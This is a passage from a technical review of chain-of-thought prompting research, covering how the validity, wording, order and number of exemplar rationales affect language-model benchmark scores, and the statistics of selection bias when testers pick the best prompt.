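When the numbers and words in the exemplars' rationales were both irrelevant to the questions, text-davinci-002 did worse than with no rationales at all. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its replies and found that 15 were not about the question asked, but often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. The model had copied the pattern in the prompt, where each question was followed by a solution to some other problem. It therefore learns from exemplars how a rationale relates to its question, even though the validity of the reasoning has little effect.

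Flan-PaLM, whose training had included arithmetic problems with written reasoning, behaved differently. Every kind of rationale, including one about the wrong problem with the wrong numbers, raised its score from 21.8 to about 64 percent. The answer format cannot explain the rise, because exemplars without rationales have the same format. The method and facts in the rationales cannot explain it either, because damaging them had no effect. The remaining explanation is that rationales signal the model to reason before answering, and the Flan-PaLM results isolate this effect about as cleanly as any in these experiments.

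An instruction can give the same signal, and Kojima and colleagues tested whether adding one to exemplars helps. They began each exemplar's rationale with "Let's think step by step." The score of text-davinci-002 went from 93.0 to 92.8 percent on MultiArith and from 48.7 to 51.5 percent on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain is small enough to be noise, as one would expect if the rationales already prompt the model to reason.

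### Symbols, equations and words

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divided exemplars differently. They distinguished symbols, such as numbers and dates; patterns, such as equations or a fixed sentence structure; and text, meaning all the other words. They changed one of these at a time, mainly in prompts for the 62-billion-weight PaLM model. On GSM8K, the scores in percent were:

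| Rationales in the exemplars | Score |
|---|---|
| Decimals in place of whole numbers | 28.2 |
| Unchanged | 27.4 |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7 |
| False equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
| Inverted word order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2 |
| Equations removed, words kept | 21.5 |
| People and objects that differ from the question's | 16.6 |
| Equations only | 10.0 |
| No rationales | 10.1 |

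A prompt whose exemplars used symbols instead of numbers, as in α + λ = π, produced nearly all of the gain, although the model could not have learned any arithmetic from it. False equations in the exemplars did little harm. The facts in arithmetic exemplars therefore hardly matter, at least when the model can already add.

Changing the people and objects hurt performance far more than introducing Greek letters or decimals did. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh kept the question about Shawn's toys but wrote the rationale about Teddy's cookies. With the Greek letters and decimals, they also changed the question to match. As with the results on relevance, a strange exemplar does little harm if its parts are consistent with each other.

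Equations alone gave no benefit, as Wei and colleagues had found on GSM8K with a larger model. One test question shows why the words help. It asks for the total number of legs in a pet shop with 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. With equation-only exemplars, the model added 5, 2 and 10 and answered 17. With full rationales, it first wrote that dogs and cats have four legs each and birds two, and then calculated 48. None of the exemplars mentions legs, so the model supplied the leg counts itself, and writing in sentences gave it a place to do so.

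False facts can still sharply reduce accuracy on other tasks, such as the plausibility test about athletes, where each rationale names the athlete's sport and then the action's. Accuracy was 93.7 percent with correct rationales and 71.1 percent without rationales. Replacing each action with the word ACTIVITY lowered it only to 92.1 percent. But when Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh substituted the wrong sport, such as soccer for basketball, accuracy fell to 46.0 percent, slightly below guessing.

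This is likely because fact and method are hard to separate in the sports task. The method is to answer yes if the two sports match, so an exemplar that names the wrong sport can contradict that rule. An arithmetic exemplar with a false sum still shows which operations to use.

### Mismatched exemplars

An appendix by Zhang and colleagues shows that the choice of rationale matters, although the results so far might suggest that almost any will do. They started with eight handwritten exemplars, with which text-davinci-002 scored 91.7 percent on MultiArith, and shuffled one component at a time among them.

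| Component shuffled | What still fits together | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 91.7 |
| Questions | Rationale and answer | 73.8 |
| Rationales | Question and answer | 43.8 |
| Answers | Question and rationale | 17.0 |

Kojima and colleagues measured 33.8 percent for the same model with eight exemplars that had no rationales. Shuffling the answers lowered the score further, to about that of direct prompting without exemplars.

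Zhang and colleagues suggest that the random-label results, which this appears to contradict, may not carry over to chain-of-thought prompts. But shuffling answers differs from randomizing labels. A random sentiment label conflicts with an association the model learned in training, and the scoring program still forces a choice among a few labels. With shuffled answers, Roger's rationale might end in "5 + 6 = 11" and be followed by "The answer is 39." In every such exemplar, the final number is unrelated to the reasoning before it. A model that continues this pattern can solve the problem correctly and then write a different number, and the score records only that number. The drop to 17.0 percent therefore doesn't establish that the model reasoned any worse.

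Wang and colleagues' invalid rationales avoid this problem because their last equation always yields the stated answer. That is probably the main reason invalid reasoning lowered scores by 9 points in one experiment while mismatched answers lowered them by 75 in the other, although the tests also differ.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a flawed exemplar leading a model to a wrong answer. In the exemplar, Wendy bakes 4 cupcakes and 29 cookies and has 24 pastries left after a sale, so she sold 9. The exemplar sets up an equation, breaks off, and gives the answer as 29. The test question asked how long a chef would take to cook 8 remaining potatoes at 6 minutes each. The model also set up an equation that did not help solve the problem, and answered 72 instead of 48.

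Shuffling the questions makes every rationale irrelevant to its question, yet the score on MultiArith only dropped to 73.8 percent. On GSM8K, irrelevant rationales took the same model below direct prompting. The difference may be because MultiArith problems are easier, or because the question that belongs to each rationale is still somewhere in the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

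### Method from the prompt, facts from training

Experiments on large commercial models cannot establish whether a model took its method from the exemplars, because nobody outside the company knows what was in the training data. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, avoided this problem by training small Transformers on artificial data, in which letters have numerical values connected by fixed rules, such as B always equaling A plus 1. The training texts contained only short fragments of each chain of letters, mixed with irrelevant letters. The test required the models to produce the whole chain, with the letters in the right order and every value correct.

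Without exemplars, the models almost never produced the right letters in the right order. But when given the correct chain up to some point, they already calculated the next value as accurately as they ever did. After seeing one or two completed chains, they reproduced the order and filled in the new values, and their accuracy on whole chains rose sharply. So they got the order, which is the method here, from the prompt, and the rules connecting neighbouring letters, which are the facts, from training.

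Yin and Wang found that the models copied the order using induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what came after it. To do this, the models needed at least two layers and training fragments at least about 30% as long as the full chain.

These models are tiny, and copying a sequence of letters is a very simple method. Still, the complete order never occurred in training, so the exemplars gave the models something they could not have recalled. In such a case, it would be misleading to say that the exemplars only revealed what the model could do without them.

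### Exemplars as evidence about the task

One theory brings many of these results together by treating exemplars as evidence about which task the model faces. On this view, a model has met many kinds of text in training. Given a prompt, it behaves as if it assigned a probability to each possible task $t$ and averaged the answers that the tasks would lead to:

$$p(y\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_{t} p(y\mid x,t)\;p(t\mid \text{prompt})$$

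Here $x$ is the test question and $y$ is the reply. The first factor describes how the model answers if the task is $t$, and depends on the model's training. The second describes how strongly the prompt points to $t$, and is the only factor that exemplars change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two possible tasks, "reason first" and "answer at once", that a model starts with a probability of 0.1 for "reason first", and that each exemplar with a rationale is five times as likely under "reason first" as under "answer at once". By Bayes' rule, each exemplar multiplies the odds of "reason first" by 5. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 5 to 9 after one exemplar, 25 to 9 after two and 125 to 9 after three.

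| Exemplars | Starting at 0.10 | Starting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.74 | over 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.93 | over 0.999 |

If the model solves 60 percent of problems when it reasons and 15 percent when it doesn't, its expected score rises from about 20 percent to 57 percent over three exemplars. The model that starts with a 0.99 probability of reasoning already scores just under 60 percent, so it has almost nothing to gain. One would expect roughly this difference between a base model and one trained to reason.

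Conversely, if each exemplar without a rationale divides the odds of reasoning by 5, eight of them reduce the second model's probability of reasoning from 0.99 to below 0.001. Flan-PaLM's 21.8 percent with answer-only exemplars looks like an example of this, since the model was well able to reason but followed the exemplars and answered directly. Greedy decoding also makes the change more abrupt than the averages suggest, because in the simplest case the model would switch from answering directly to reasoning when the probability of reasoning passes one half.

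The theory also explains why clear exemplars can work better than correct ones. On a sorting task, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh got 60.6 percent with rationales of the form 1 < 2 < … < 9, which could just as well be counting. The score rose to 80.0 percent when the rationales used larger, unevenly spaced numbers, such as 11 < 23 < 34, which make it clearer that the task is sorting.

### A theoretical bound from 2026

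Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, try to turn this picture into theorems. They assume a finite set of tasks, each with some probability at the outset. Each task assigns exactly one answer to every question, the exemplars are independent draws from the true task $t^*$, and any two tasks produce statistically different examples. They also assume that training has produced the ideal predictor given by the sum over tasks. Then, with high probability and for a large enough number $N$ of exemplars,

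$$\big|\,p(y\mid \text{prompt})-p(y\mid x,t^*)\,\big|\le \beta e^{-\alpha N}$$

for some positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The model comes to behave as if it knew the task, and the error shrinks exponentially. The result also covers prompts with a wrong instruction, provided that the instruction doesn't change from exemplar to exemplar in conflicting ways. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it cannot predict whether three exemplars suffice or three hundred.

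Their main bound concerns prompts unlike those in training. Let $\ell(z)$ be the difference between the model's output and an ideal model's output on a prompt $z$. Tong and colleagues draw a straight line from $z$ to some training prompt, in the space of numerical vectors by which the model represents text. They assume that the loss changes at a limited rate along the line, and that training prompts cover part of it. In its informal version, the bound is

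$$\ell(z)\le O\big(\kappa^{L^2}\big)\,\sup_{z'\in D_0}\ell(z')$$

where $D_0$ is the set of training prompts, $\kappa>1$ grows with the distance from them, and $L$ measures how steeply the loss can change. Ambiguous exemplars make $L$ large. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?" could ask for a capital or a largest city, and a small change to the prompt could tip the answer. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" settles the matter. For chain-of-thought exemplars, a similar bound adds up one term per step, so reasoning should help when each step is familiar from training and the exemplars make it clear.

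The informal version omits a term. If $l$ is the most that the loss can change along the line, the full theorem has, for any whole number $n\ge 1$,

$$\ell(z)\le A^{n}\sup_{z'\in D_0}\ell(z')+\big(1+A^{n}\big)\frac{l}{2\sqrt n}$$

where $A$ is 4 divided by the fraction of the line that training prompts cover, and so at least 4. With the $n$ that Tong and colleagues choose, the second term is never below 2.5, even for a model that is perfect on its training prompts. The definition of $l$ already gives the simpler and always tighter bound $\ell(z)\le\sup\ell(z')+l$. The elaborate theorem therefore adds nothing to the observation that a loss which changes slowly cannot change much. The coverage assumption is also awkward, because real prompts are separate points and cover no length of any line unless one counts the regions around them.

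The accompanying experiments support the general idea better than they support the bound. In one, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights had to give the sport associated with a country. It scored 60.2 percent with eight exemplars that clearly identified the rule and 20.2 percent with eight ambiguous ones. Another experiment broke seven-digit addition into steps. Steps that the model could already do improved accuracy, while steps that still required seven-digit addition reduced it to below the level without reasoning. But Tong and colleagues had also trained the model on 500,000 examples of the first kind of breakdown, so the comparison favours that kind.

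The assumption that each question has exactly one answer is hard to reconcile with results on damaged exemplars. It implies that a single wrong label has zero probability under the true task and therefore rules that task out. In the experiments of Min and colleagues, 16 random labels usually lowered scores by a few points. One can repair the theory by allowing for errors in the exemplars, or by giving sensible tasks a very high starting probability. That would also explain why text-davinci-002 wrote valid reasoning after eight invalid rationales. But nobody has measured these starting probabilities independently, and someone with enough freedom to choose them can make the sum over tasks fit almost any result after the fact.

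The predicted benefit of more exemplars also doesn't appear, even in the artificial setting where it should be easiest to find. Yin and Wang's small Transformers stopped improving after one exemplar or got worse. Yin and Wang suggest that extra completed chains make the prompt less like the fragments in the training data. If so, an exemplar both identifies the task and moves the prompt further from the training data, and the exponential bound accounts only for the first effect.

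## How the wording of the reasoning changes the score

Two testers who each write eight sound rationales will write different ones. The choice between the two sets can change a model's score by several points, and on some tasks by twenty or more.

### Three writers, one set of questions

Wei and colleagues checked whether their results depended on one person's style. Three co-authors, Annotators A, B and C, each wrote rationales for the same exemplar questions, told only to write out the reasoning step by step. Annotator A also wrote a terser set for arithmetic. The rationales differ only slightly. In the problem about computers installed in a server room from Monday to Thursday, A simply used 4 days, while C first explained that Monday to Thursday makes 4 days. Wei and colleagues also drew three random sets of eight exemplars from GSM8K, with solutions by crowd workers. The table gives the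 largest LaMDA model's scores in percent, averaged over five exemplar orders. "Sports" is the plausibility test about athletes.

| Rationales | GSM8K | MAWPS | Sports | Last letters | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Annotator A | 14.3 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Annotator B | 15.5 | 58.2 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Annotator C | 17.6 | 60.1 | 81.1 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
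| Annotator A, terse | 11.1 | 59.6 | – | – | – |
| Crowd workers | 12.6 to 12.7 | 53.9 to 60.9 | – | – | – |

Every set of rationales beat direct prompting, but no writer's set was best on every task. C's rationales did best of the three on arithmetic and worst on the last-letter and coin-flip tasks. On coin flips, C's scored 28 points lower than A's, which count the flips, note whether the number is even or odd, and derive the final side from that. The coin-flip score also depended heavily on the order of the exemplars for B's and C's rationales, with standard deviations of 7.9 and 11.1 points, compared with 0.3 for A's. C's score is an average over five orders, which leaves an uncertainty of about 5 points, so order alone does not explain the 28-point gap.

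The effect was more extreme in preliminary experiments where the model had to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried their best but could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third, the other two would have had good reason to report that the model couldn't reverse a short list. Several failed prompts are therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because a single prompt that works would show that it can.

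### Sixteen combinations per task

Three writers are too few to show how scores are distributed. Ye and Durrett (2023), in *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, had the model write alternative rationales. They started with eight exemplars, or nine for one of the tests, each with a "seed" rationale, usually written by a crowd worker. To get new rationales for one exemplar, they prompted the model with the other exemplars and had it answer that exemplar's question 40 times at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, they kept up to eight rationales that ended in the correct answer and added the seed. Picking one rationale for each question gives a complete prompt, which they call a combination.

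They drew 16 random combinations for each of four tests and ran them on Codex. For comparison, they put the seed rationales in 16 random orders. ECQA consists of CommonsenseQA questions with written explanations. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Seed | Wording varied: lowest | Average | Highest | Order varied: lowest | Highest |
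|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.9 | 57.7 | 61.8 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| ECQA | 74.9 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 71.8 | 76.2 |
| e-SNLI | 71.8 | 60.3 | 72.3 | 80.1 | 68.7 | 76.2 |
| StrategyQA | 74.0 | 69.8 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 76.8 |

The human-written seed rationales had no clear advantage, scoring about as well as an average combination. On e-SNLI, a tester using a single prompt could have reported anything from 60 to 80 percent for the same model. Ye and Durrett conclude that wording matters more than order, but the evidence comes mostly from e-SNLI. On the other three tests, the spreads from wording and from order differ by less than 2 points.

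### How much of a spread is chance

Even 16 equally good prompts would not get 16 equal scores. If a prompt's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $N$ questions, the standard error of the measured score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

and the measured score lies within one standard error of the true one about two times in three. At 62 percent accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K and 3.0 points on 256 questions. Greedy decoding doesn't remove it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from sampling different answers to one question from the noise that comes from which questions the test happens to contain. Fixing the decoding removes only the noise in the answers.

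Picking the highest-scoring of several prompts biases the reported score upward. The highest of $K$ independent, normally distributed scores lies on average $\kappa_K$ standard errors above their common mean, where $\kappa_K$ is 0.56 for 2 scores, 1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. So if 16 prompts are equally good and their errors on 256 questions are independent, the best score will be on average about 5.4 points above the prompts' true accuracy.

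Fully independent errors would require a fresh set of questions for each prompt. Testers normally run all prompts on the same questions, and this reduces the luck. A batch of unusually hard questions lowers every score together and doesn't affect which prompt comes first. Only the questions on which the prompts disagree can separate them. Suppose that two prompts both score 62 percent on 256 questions, and that on 60 of these exactly one of the two gives the right answer. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then $\sqrt{60}/256$, or 3.0 points. With separate questions, it would be 4.3. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two prompts' marks on the same question, the expected luck of the best prompt is

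$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{N}}$$

Sixty disagreements in 256 correspond to a correlation of 0.5. In points, at 62 percent accuracy:

| Prompts tried | 256 questions, independent errors | 256 questions, ρ = 0.5 | 1,319 questions, independent errors | 1,319 questions, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
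| 50 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the difference between two models' results has about the same variance as one model's result, which implies a correlation near 0.5. Two prompts for one model may well agree more often than two models do, which would reduce the chance variation in the difference between their scores.

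With a correlation of 0.5, the highest and lowest of 16 equally good prompts would differ by chance by about 7.6 points on 256 questions and 3.3 on 1,319. Ye and Durrett describe their labelled test set only as small. If it had 256 questions, their 8.3-point spread on GSM8K would be barely larger than expected by chance, as would their spreads on ECQA and StrategyQA. Their 20-point spread on e-SNLI is far too large to be due to chance.

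When prompts really do differ, the best score is partly merit and partly luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected size of the lucky part:

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects true differences. The best GSM8K combination scored 4.2 points above the average. With the same correlation as before, about 3.4 of those points would be luck on a test of 256 questions, but only 0.7 on a test of 1,319. The best e-SNLI combination scored 7.8 points above the average, and about 1.6 of those points would be luck even on 256 questions.

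### Why the winner needs new questions

Testing every prompt on the same questions reduces the part luck plays in the best score but doesn't remove it, so that score still overstates how well the prompt will do on other questions. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring it on another corrects this. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the reason for using separate sets differs from the usual one in machine learning, because a frozen model can't memorise the questions used to choose a prompt. The bias comes entirely from the person or program selecting the prompt with the highest score.

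*Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early medical example of choosing a prompt on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. Five of the authors wrote rationales, and the team chose the best prompt on 20 percent of the data (the development data) and tested it on the other 80 percent. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 a single exemplar with a rationale, varied which category it illustrated, and measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. When the model had to classify causal claims, the exemplar with the lowest score on the development data, 0.453, had the highest on the test data, 0.553. When it had to find health advice in one kind of abstract, the exemplar that scored highest on the development data fell from 0.510 to 0.410 on the test data. Only part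 of this fall is due to selection, since the other two exemplars also fell, by 0.05 and 0.02.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly, for programs that search for prompts automatically. Over 12 runs on a test of recognising toxic text in several languages, the search tried 152 candidate prompts. Picking the best candidate on the test data suggested that the search had missed a prompt 2.1 points better than the one it returned. Picking it on one half of the data and scoring it on the other reduced the difference to −0.1 points, so the apparent advantage was due to chance, at least on this test.

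### A search for better rationales

Ye and Durrett then searched for good combinations without using the test answers. They assumed that the tester knows the correct answers only for the exemplars but also has 256 other questions without answers.

The search needs labels to score combinations against, so Ye and Durrett first ran 48 random combinations on the 256 questions and took the most frequent answer to each question as its "silver label". This works like self-consistency, except that the votes come from different prompts. Some silver labels are wrong, and on those questions a combination scores higher if it gives the same wrong answer.

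Eight candidate rationales for each of eight exemplars give about 17 million combinations, and each would need 256 replies to evaluate. Ye and Durrett therefore scored every candidate rationale on its own and added up the results. They used two such proxy scores. To compute one-shot silver accuracy, they gave the model a single exemplar with the candidate rationale and counted how many silver labels it matched:

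$$S_{\text{acc}}(C)=\sum_{i}\sum_{q\in V}\mathbb{1}\big[f(q;e_i)=\hat a_q\big]$$

Here $C$ is a combination that uses rationale $e_i$ for exemplar $i$, $V$ is the set of 256 questions, $\hat a_q$ is the silver label of question $q$, and $f(q;e_i)$ is the model's answer when exemplar $i$ is the only one in the prompt.

One-shot log likelihood doesn't need the extra questions. It measures how probable each exemplar makes the rationales and answers of the others:

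$$S_{\text{LL}}(C)=\sum_{j}\sum_{i\neq j}\log P\big(e_j,a_j \mid q_i,e_i,a_i,q_j\big)$$

A combination scores highly if its rationales are good predictors of one another, which probably favours a uniform style.

For the final ranking, they took the 16 best combinations under each proxy score, ran all 32 as complete prompts on the 256 questions, and kept the one whose answers matched the most silver labels. Including the proxy scores, this takes about as much compute as running 50 complete prompts, plus the 48 that produced the silver labels.

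The results for Codex, in percent, are averages over four sets of exemplars:

| Test | No exemplars, step-by-step instruction | Seed | Longest candidates | Candidates most probable to the model | Search without proxy scores | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.9 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 66.0 |
| ECQA | 61.2 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 83.0 |
| e-SNLI | 49.7 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 82.8 |
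| StrategyQA | 55.1 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 69.0 | 70.7 | 71.6 |

The full search gained 3.4, 6.0, 7.6 and 0.3 points over the seed rationales, about 4 on average. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains for the first three tests.) The search without proxy scores ranked 50 random combinations by their silver accuracy, using the same total compute, and gained almost 3 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore comes from trying many combinations and checking them. The proxy scores add the rest, but they failed on StrategyQA. With a single exemplar, the model usually got fewer than half of the yes-or-no questions right, so one-shot accuracy contained no useful information.

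The gains are unlikely to be luck, because the search never used the answers to the test questions. In four trials on each dataset, the improvement was usually significant for GSM8K, ECQA and e-SNLI. The rationales chosen for GSM8K also raised the score on SVAMP, another collection of word problems, from 73.0 to 76.9 percent. On text-davinci-003, the search raised scores by 1.8 to 3.1 points, though Ye and Durrett tried only one set of exemplars on that model.

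Voting reduced the advantage of the chosen rationales. With self-consistency, they scored 3.1 points higher than the seeds on GSM8K over 5 samples and 1.1 points higher over 40, so careful wording helps less when a tester can draw many samples.

Readers could not have predicted from the text which rationales would be chosen. In one exemplar, the question is how tall some corn is after three weeks of growth. Both the seed rationale and the chosen one are correct, but the seed calculates each week's growth and adds the three numbers at the end, while the chosen one updates the height every week. On ECQA, several of the chosen rationales are shorter than the seeds and only repeat the question with the answer filled in. Ye and Durrett acknowledge that people would not necessarily find the chosen rationales better or more plausible, and suggest that some may have been chosen because they fit well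 with the others.

### Sensitivity in newer models

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence on prompt wording, which is nearly as old as the long-obsolete Codex and LaMDA. Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instruction changed both the scores and the ranking of 20 models tested on 39 tasks. In another experiment, Llama-2-70B-chat's scores differed by 45 points between its best and worst prompts. All of this work varied instructions and formats rather than rationales.

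Some of the sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring rule. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates on six tests. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they first scored answers by a common shortcut, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Under this rule, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead let the model write a reply and had a second model judge whether it matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

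The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. On ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the reported correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.90, partly because the second figure includes three more models. For the same four models, it rose only to 0.50. On MATH, where the ordinary scoring rule already accepts equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods.

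A model's overall score can stay nearly the same across templates even when its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark replies to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates. On 27 percent of the questions, and on 48 percent in GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The overall score hardly moves if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

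In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) directly measured how rewording test questions changes a model's score. A language model produced about 20 versions of each question, and another model checked that the correct answer had stayed the same. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion weights on GSM8K, MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and the harder part of MATH. Their "worst" score counts a question as correct only if the model gets every version right, while their "best" score requires only one right answer. The two scores differed by 74.7 points on average. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4 percent on the original GSM8K questions, with a worst score of 38.2 percent and a best score of 99.2 percent.

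The highest and lowest scores use the best or worst wording for each question separately, so no single prompt produces either one. The gap between them also widens as more versions are added. If a model answered 95 percent of questions correctly under any wording, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of 20 versions right only 36 percent of the time. Thakur and colleagues find that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This is largely a matter of arithmetic, since a model at 95 percent has only 5 points left to gain.

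Across all models and tests, rewording a problem as a series of explicit questions turned 48.9 percent of correct answers into wrong ones. Adding blank space, which should not matter, did so for 11.7 percent. Phi-4 replied to one split problem that it lacked information, so some rewordings may have lost part of the problem. No person checked the rewordings or the marking. The setup may also have hurt some models, since Qwen3-8B scored 48.0 percent on the original GSM8K questions while the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.6 percent.

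Neither study included the leading models of late 2026 or varied the rationales in exemplars. Together they suggest that a good scoring rule removes much of the variation in overall scores, but the answers to many individual questions still depend on the wording.

### Reporting scores over many prompts

If a score depends on the prompt, testers can run many prompts and report how the scores are distributed. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, reports each model's maximum and average scores over several prompts, and a score that combines them. *MEQA* (2025), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives low marks for reporting only the best prompt and high marks for using at least 50 varied prompts per task. *TREAT* (2025), a benchmark for models that write and review code, averages over several prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower with one of these prompts than with another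 on the task of finding security flaws.

A distribution of scores over many prompts also shows where a published score falls. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) makes this comparison for embedding models, which turn texts into numerical vectors for search and classification. Some published scores were near the bottom of the range, so the default prompt had understated the model's performance, and others were near the top.

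The average score across prompts estimates what a user with an ordinary prompt will get. The maximum score is closer to what the model can do, which is what matters for a test of dangerous capabilities, but it rises with the number of prompts even if they are all equally good. Testers who report the maximum should state how many prompts they tried and retest the best one on new questions.

A small test has few questions to spare for that purpose. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN that reuses them. After the search for prompts, SIREN repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. It uses one part to set a weight for each shortlisted prompt and the other to score the prompts, then averages the weighted results over all splits. In the paper's main experiments, a prompt with score $s_k$, between 0 and 1, gets a weight proportional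 to $e^{s_k}$. A prompt that scores 66 percent therefore counts only 8 percent more than one that scores 58 percent, so the estimate stays close to the plain average of the shortlist. Estimating how the single best prompt would perform requires weights that favor high-scoring prompts much more strongly, which the method allows.

Twenty prompts on 256 questions produce 5,120 marks, but the marks on one question are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the standard error far too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered data and recommends reporting the differences between models question by question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the problem by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical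 evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small.

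## Number, order and length of exemplars

A tester who has settled the wording of eight exemplars can still arrange them in 40,320 orders. The tester can also use more or fewer exemplars, or choose problems with longer or shorter solutions.

### Order

When a model answers directly, the order of the exemplars can greatly affect its accuracy. Wei and colleagues cite a result from Zhao and colleagues (2021) on SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Reordering the exemplars moved GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3 percent, little better than guessing, to 93.4 percent, close to the best result at the time.

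In Wei and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, different exemplar orders gave nearly the same score, probably because arithmetic answers are mostly different numbers. On a test with two labels, several exemplars in a row can share a label, which biases the model towards repeating it. The calculation the model writes before answering an arithmetic question probably also reduces the effect of order, because it points to one answer.

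The coin-flip task was the exception, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the same bias, since its answer is always yes or no. That can only be part of the explanation, because the prompts by Annotators A, B and C all contained the same labels, yet order hardly affected the score with A's rationales. Those rationales track the coin step by step to its final side, which probably reduces the effect of label bias.

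Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, argue that order still matters in arithmetic. They shuffled Wei and colleagues' eight exemplars ten times on GSM8K, and the lowest score was 59.8 percent, 3.3 points below the published 63.1 percent for Codex. They describe the published figure as an average, but Wei and colleagues measured it with a single order. Shum and colleagues got 61.8 percent with the same exemplars in another experiment, only 2 points above the lowest score. If ten orders are equally good, and their right-or-wrong results on the same question correlate at 0.5, the lowest score on 1,319 questions should fall about 1.5 points below the average by chance. The ten shuffles are therefore weak evidence of an order effect, as is Ye and Durrett's order test on GSM8K.

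A second experiment gives slightly better evidence. After an automatic search chose both the exemplars and their order, Shum and colleagues tried five random orders of the same exemplars. The chosen order scored 68.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 66.6 to 67.8 percent for the random orders, and also scored highest on another arithmetic test and on last-letter concatenation. But the full method averaged only 67.6 percent on GSM8K over three runs, so the 68.4 percent may come from a lucky run.

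### From one exemplar to twelve

Wei and colleagues varied the number of exemplars on five tests and found that chain-of-thought prompting generally kept its advantage over direct prompting, in which the exemplars contain only questions and answers. In preliminary experiments, doubling the number of exemplars for direct prompting from 8 to 16 did not bring it level with chain-of-thought prompting.

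In *EffiReason-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B with 1, 4, 8 and 12 exemplars, which GPT-4o drafted and people checked. The tests were GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, LogiQA (questions from logic examinations) and 500 problems from MATH. They mainly wanted to shorten the model's reasoning, so they compared ordinary chain of thought with three more concise styles.

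Ordinary chain of thought had high accuracy on most of the tests with one or more exemplars. Skeleton-of-Thought, in which the model writes an outline and then fills it in, gained the most from further exemplars. Without exemplars, it scored 70.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 90.6 percent for ordinary chain of thought. With more exemplars, it came close to ordinary chain of thought on both mathematics tests, and with four or more it was ahead on CommonsenseQA. A plausible explanation is that the model could already reason step by step but needed several examples of the outline format.

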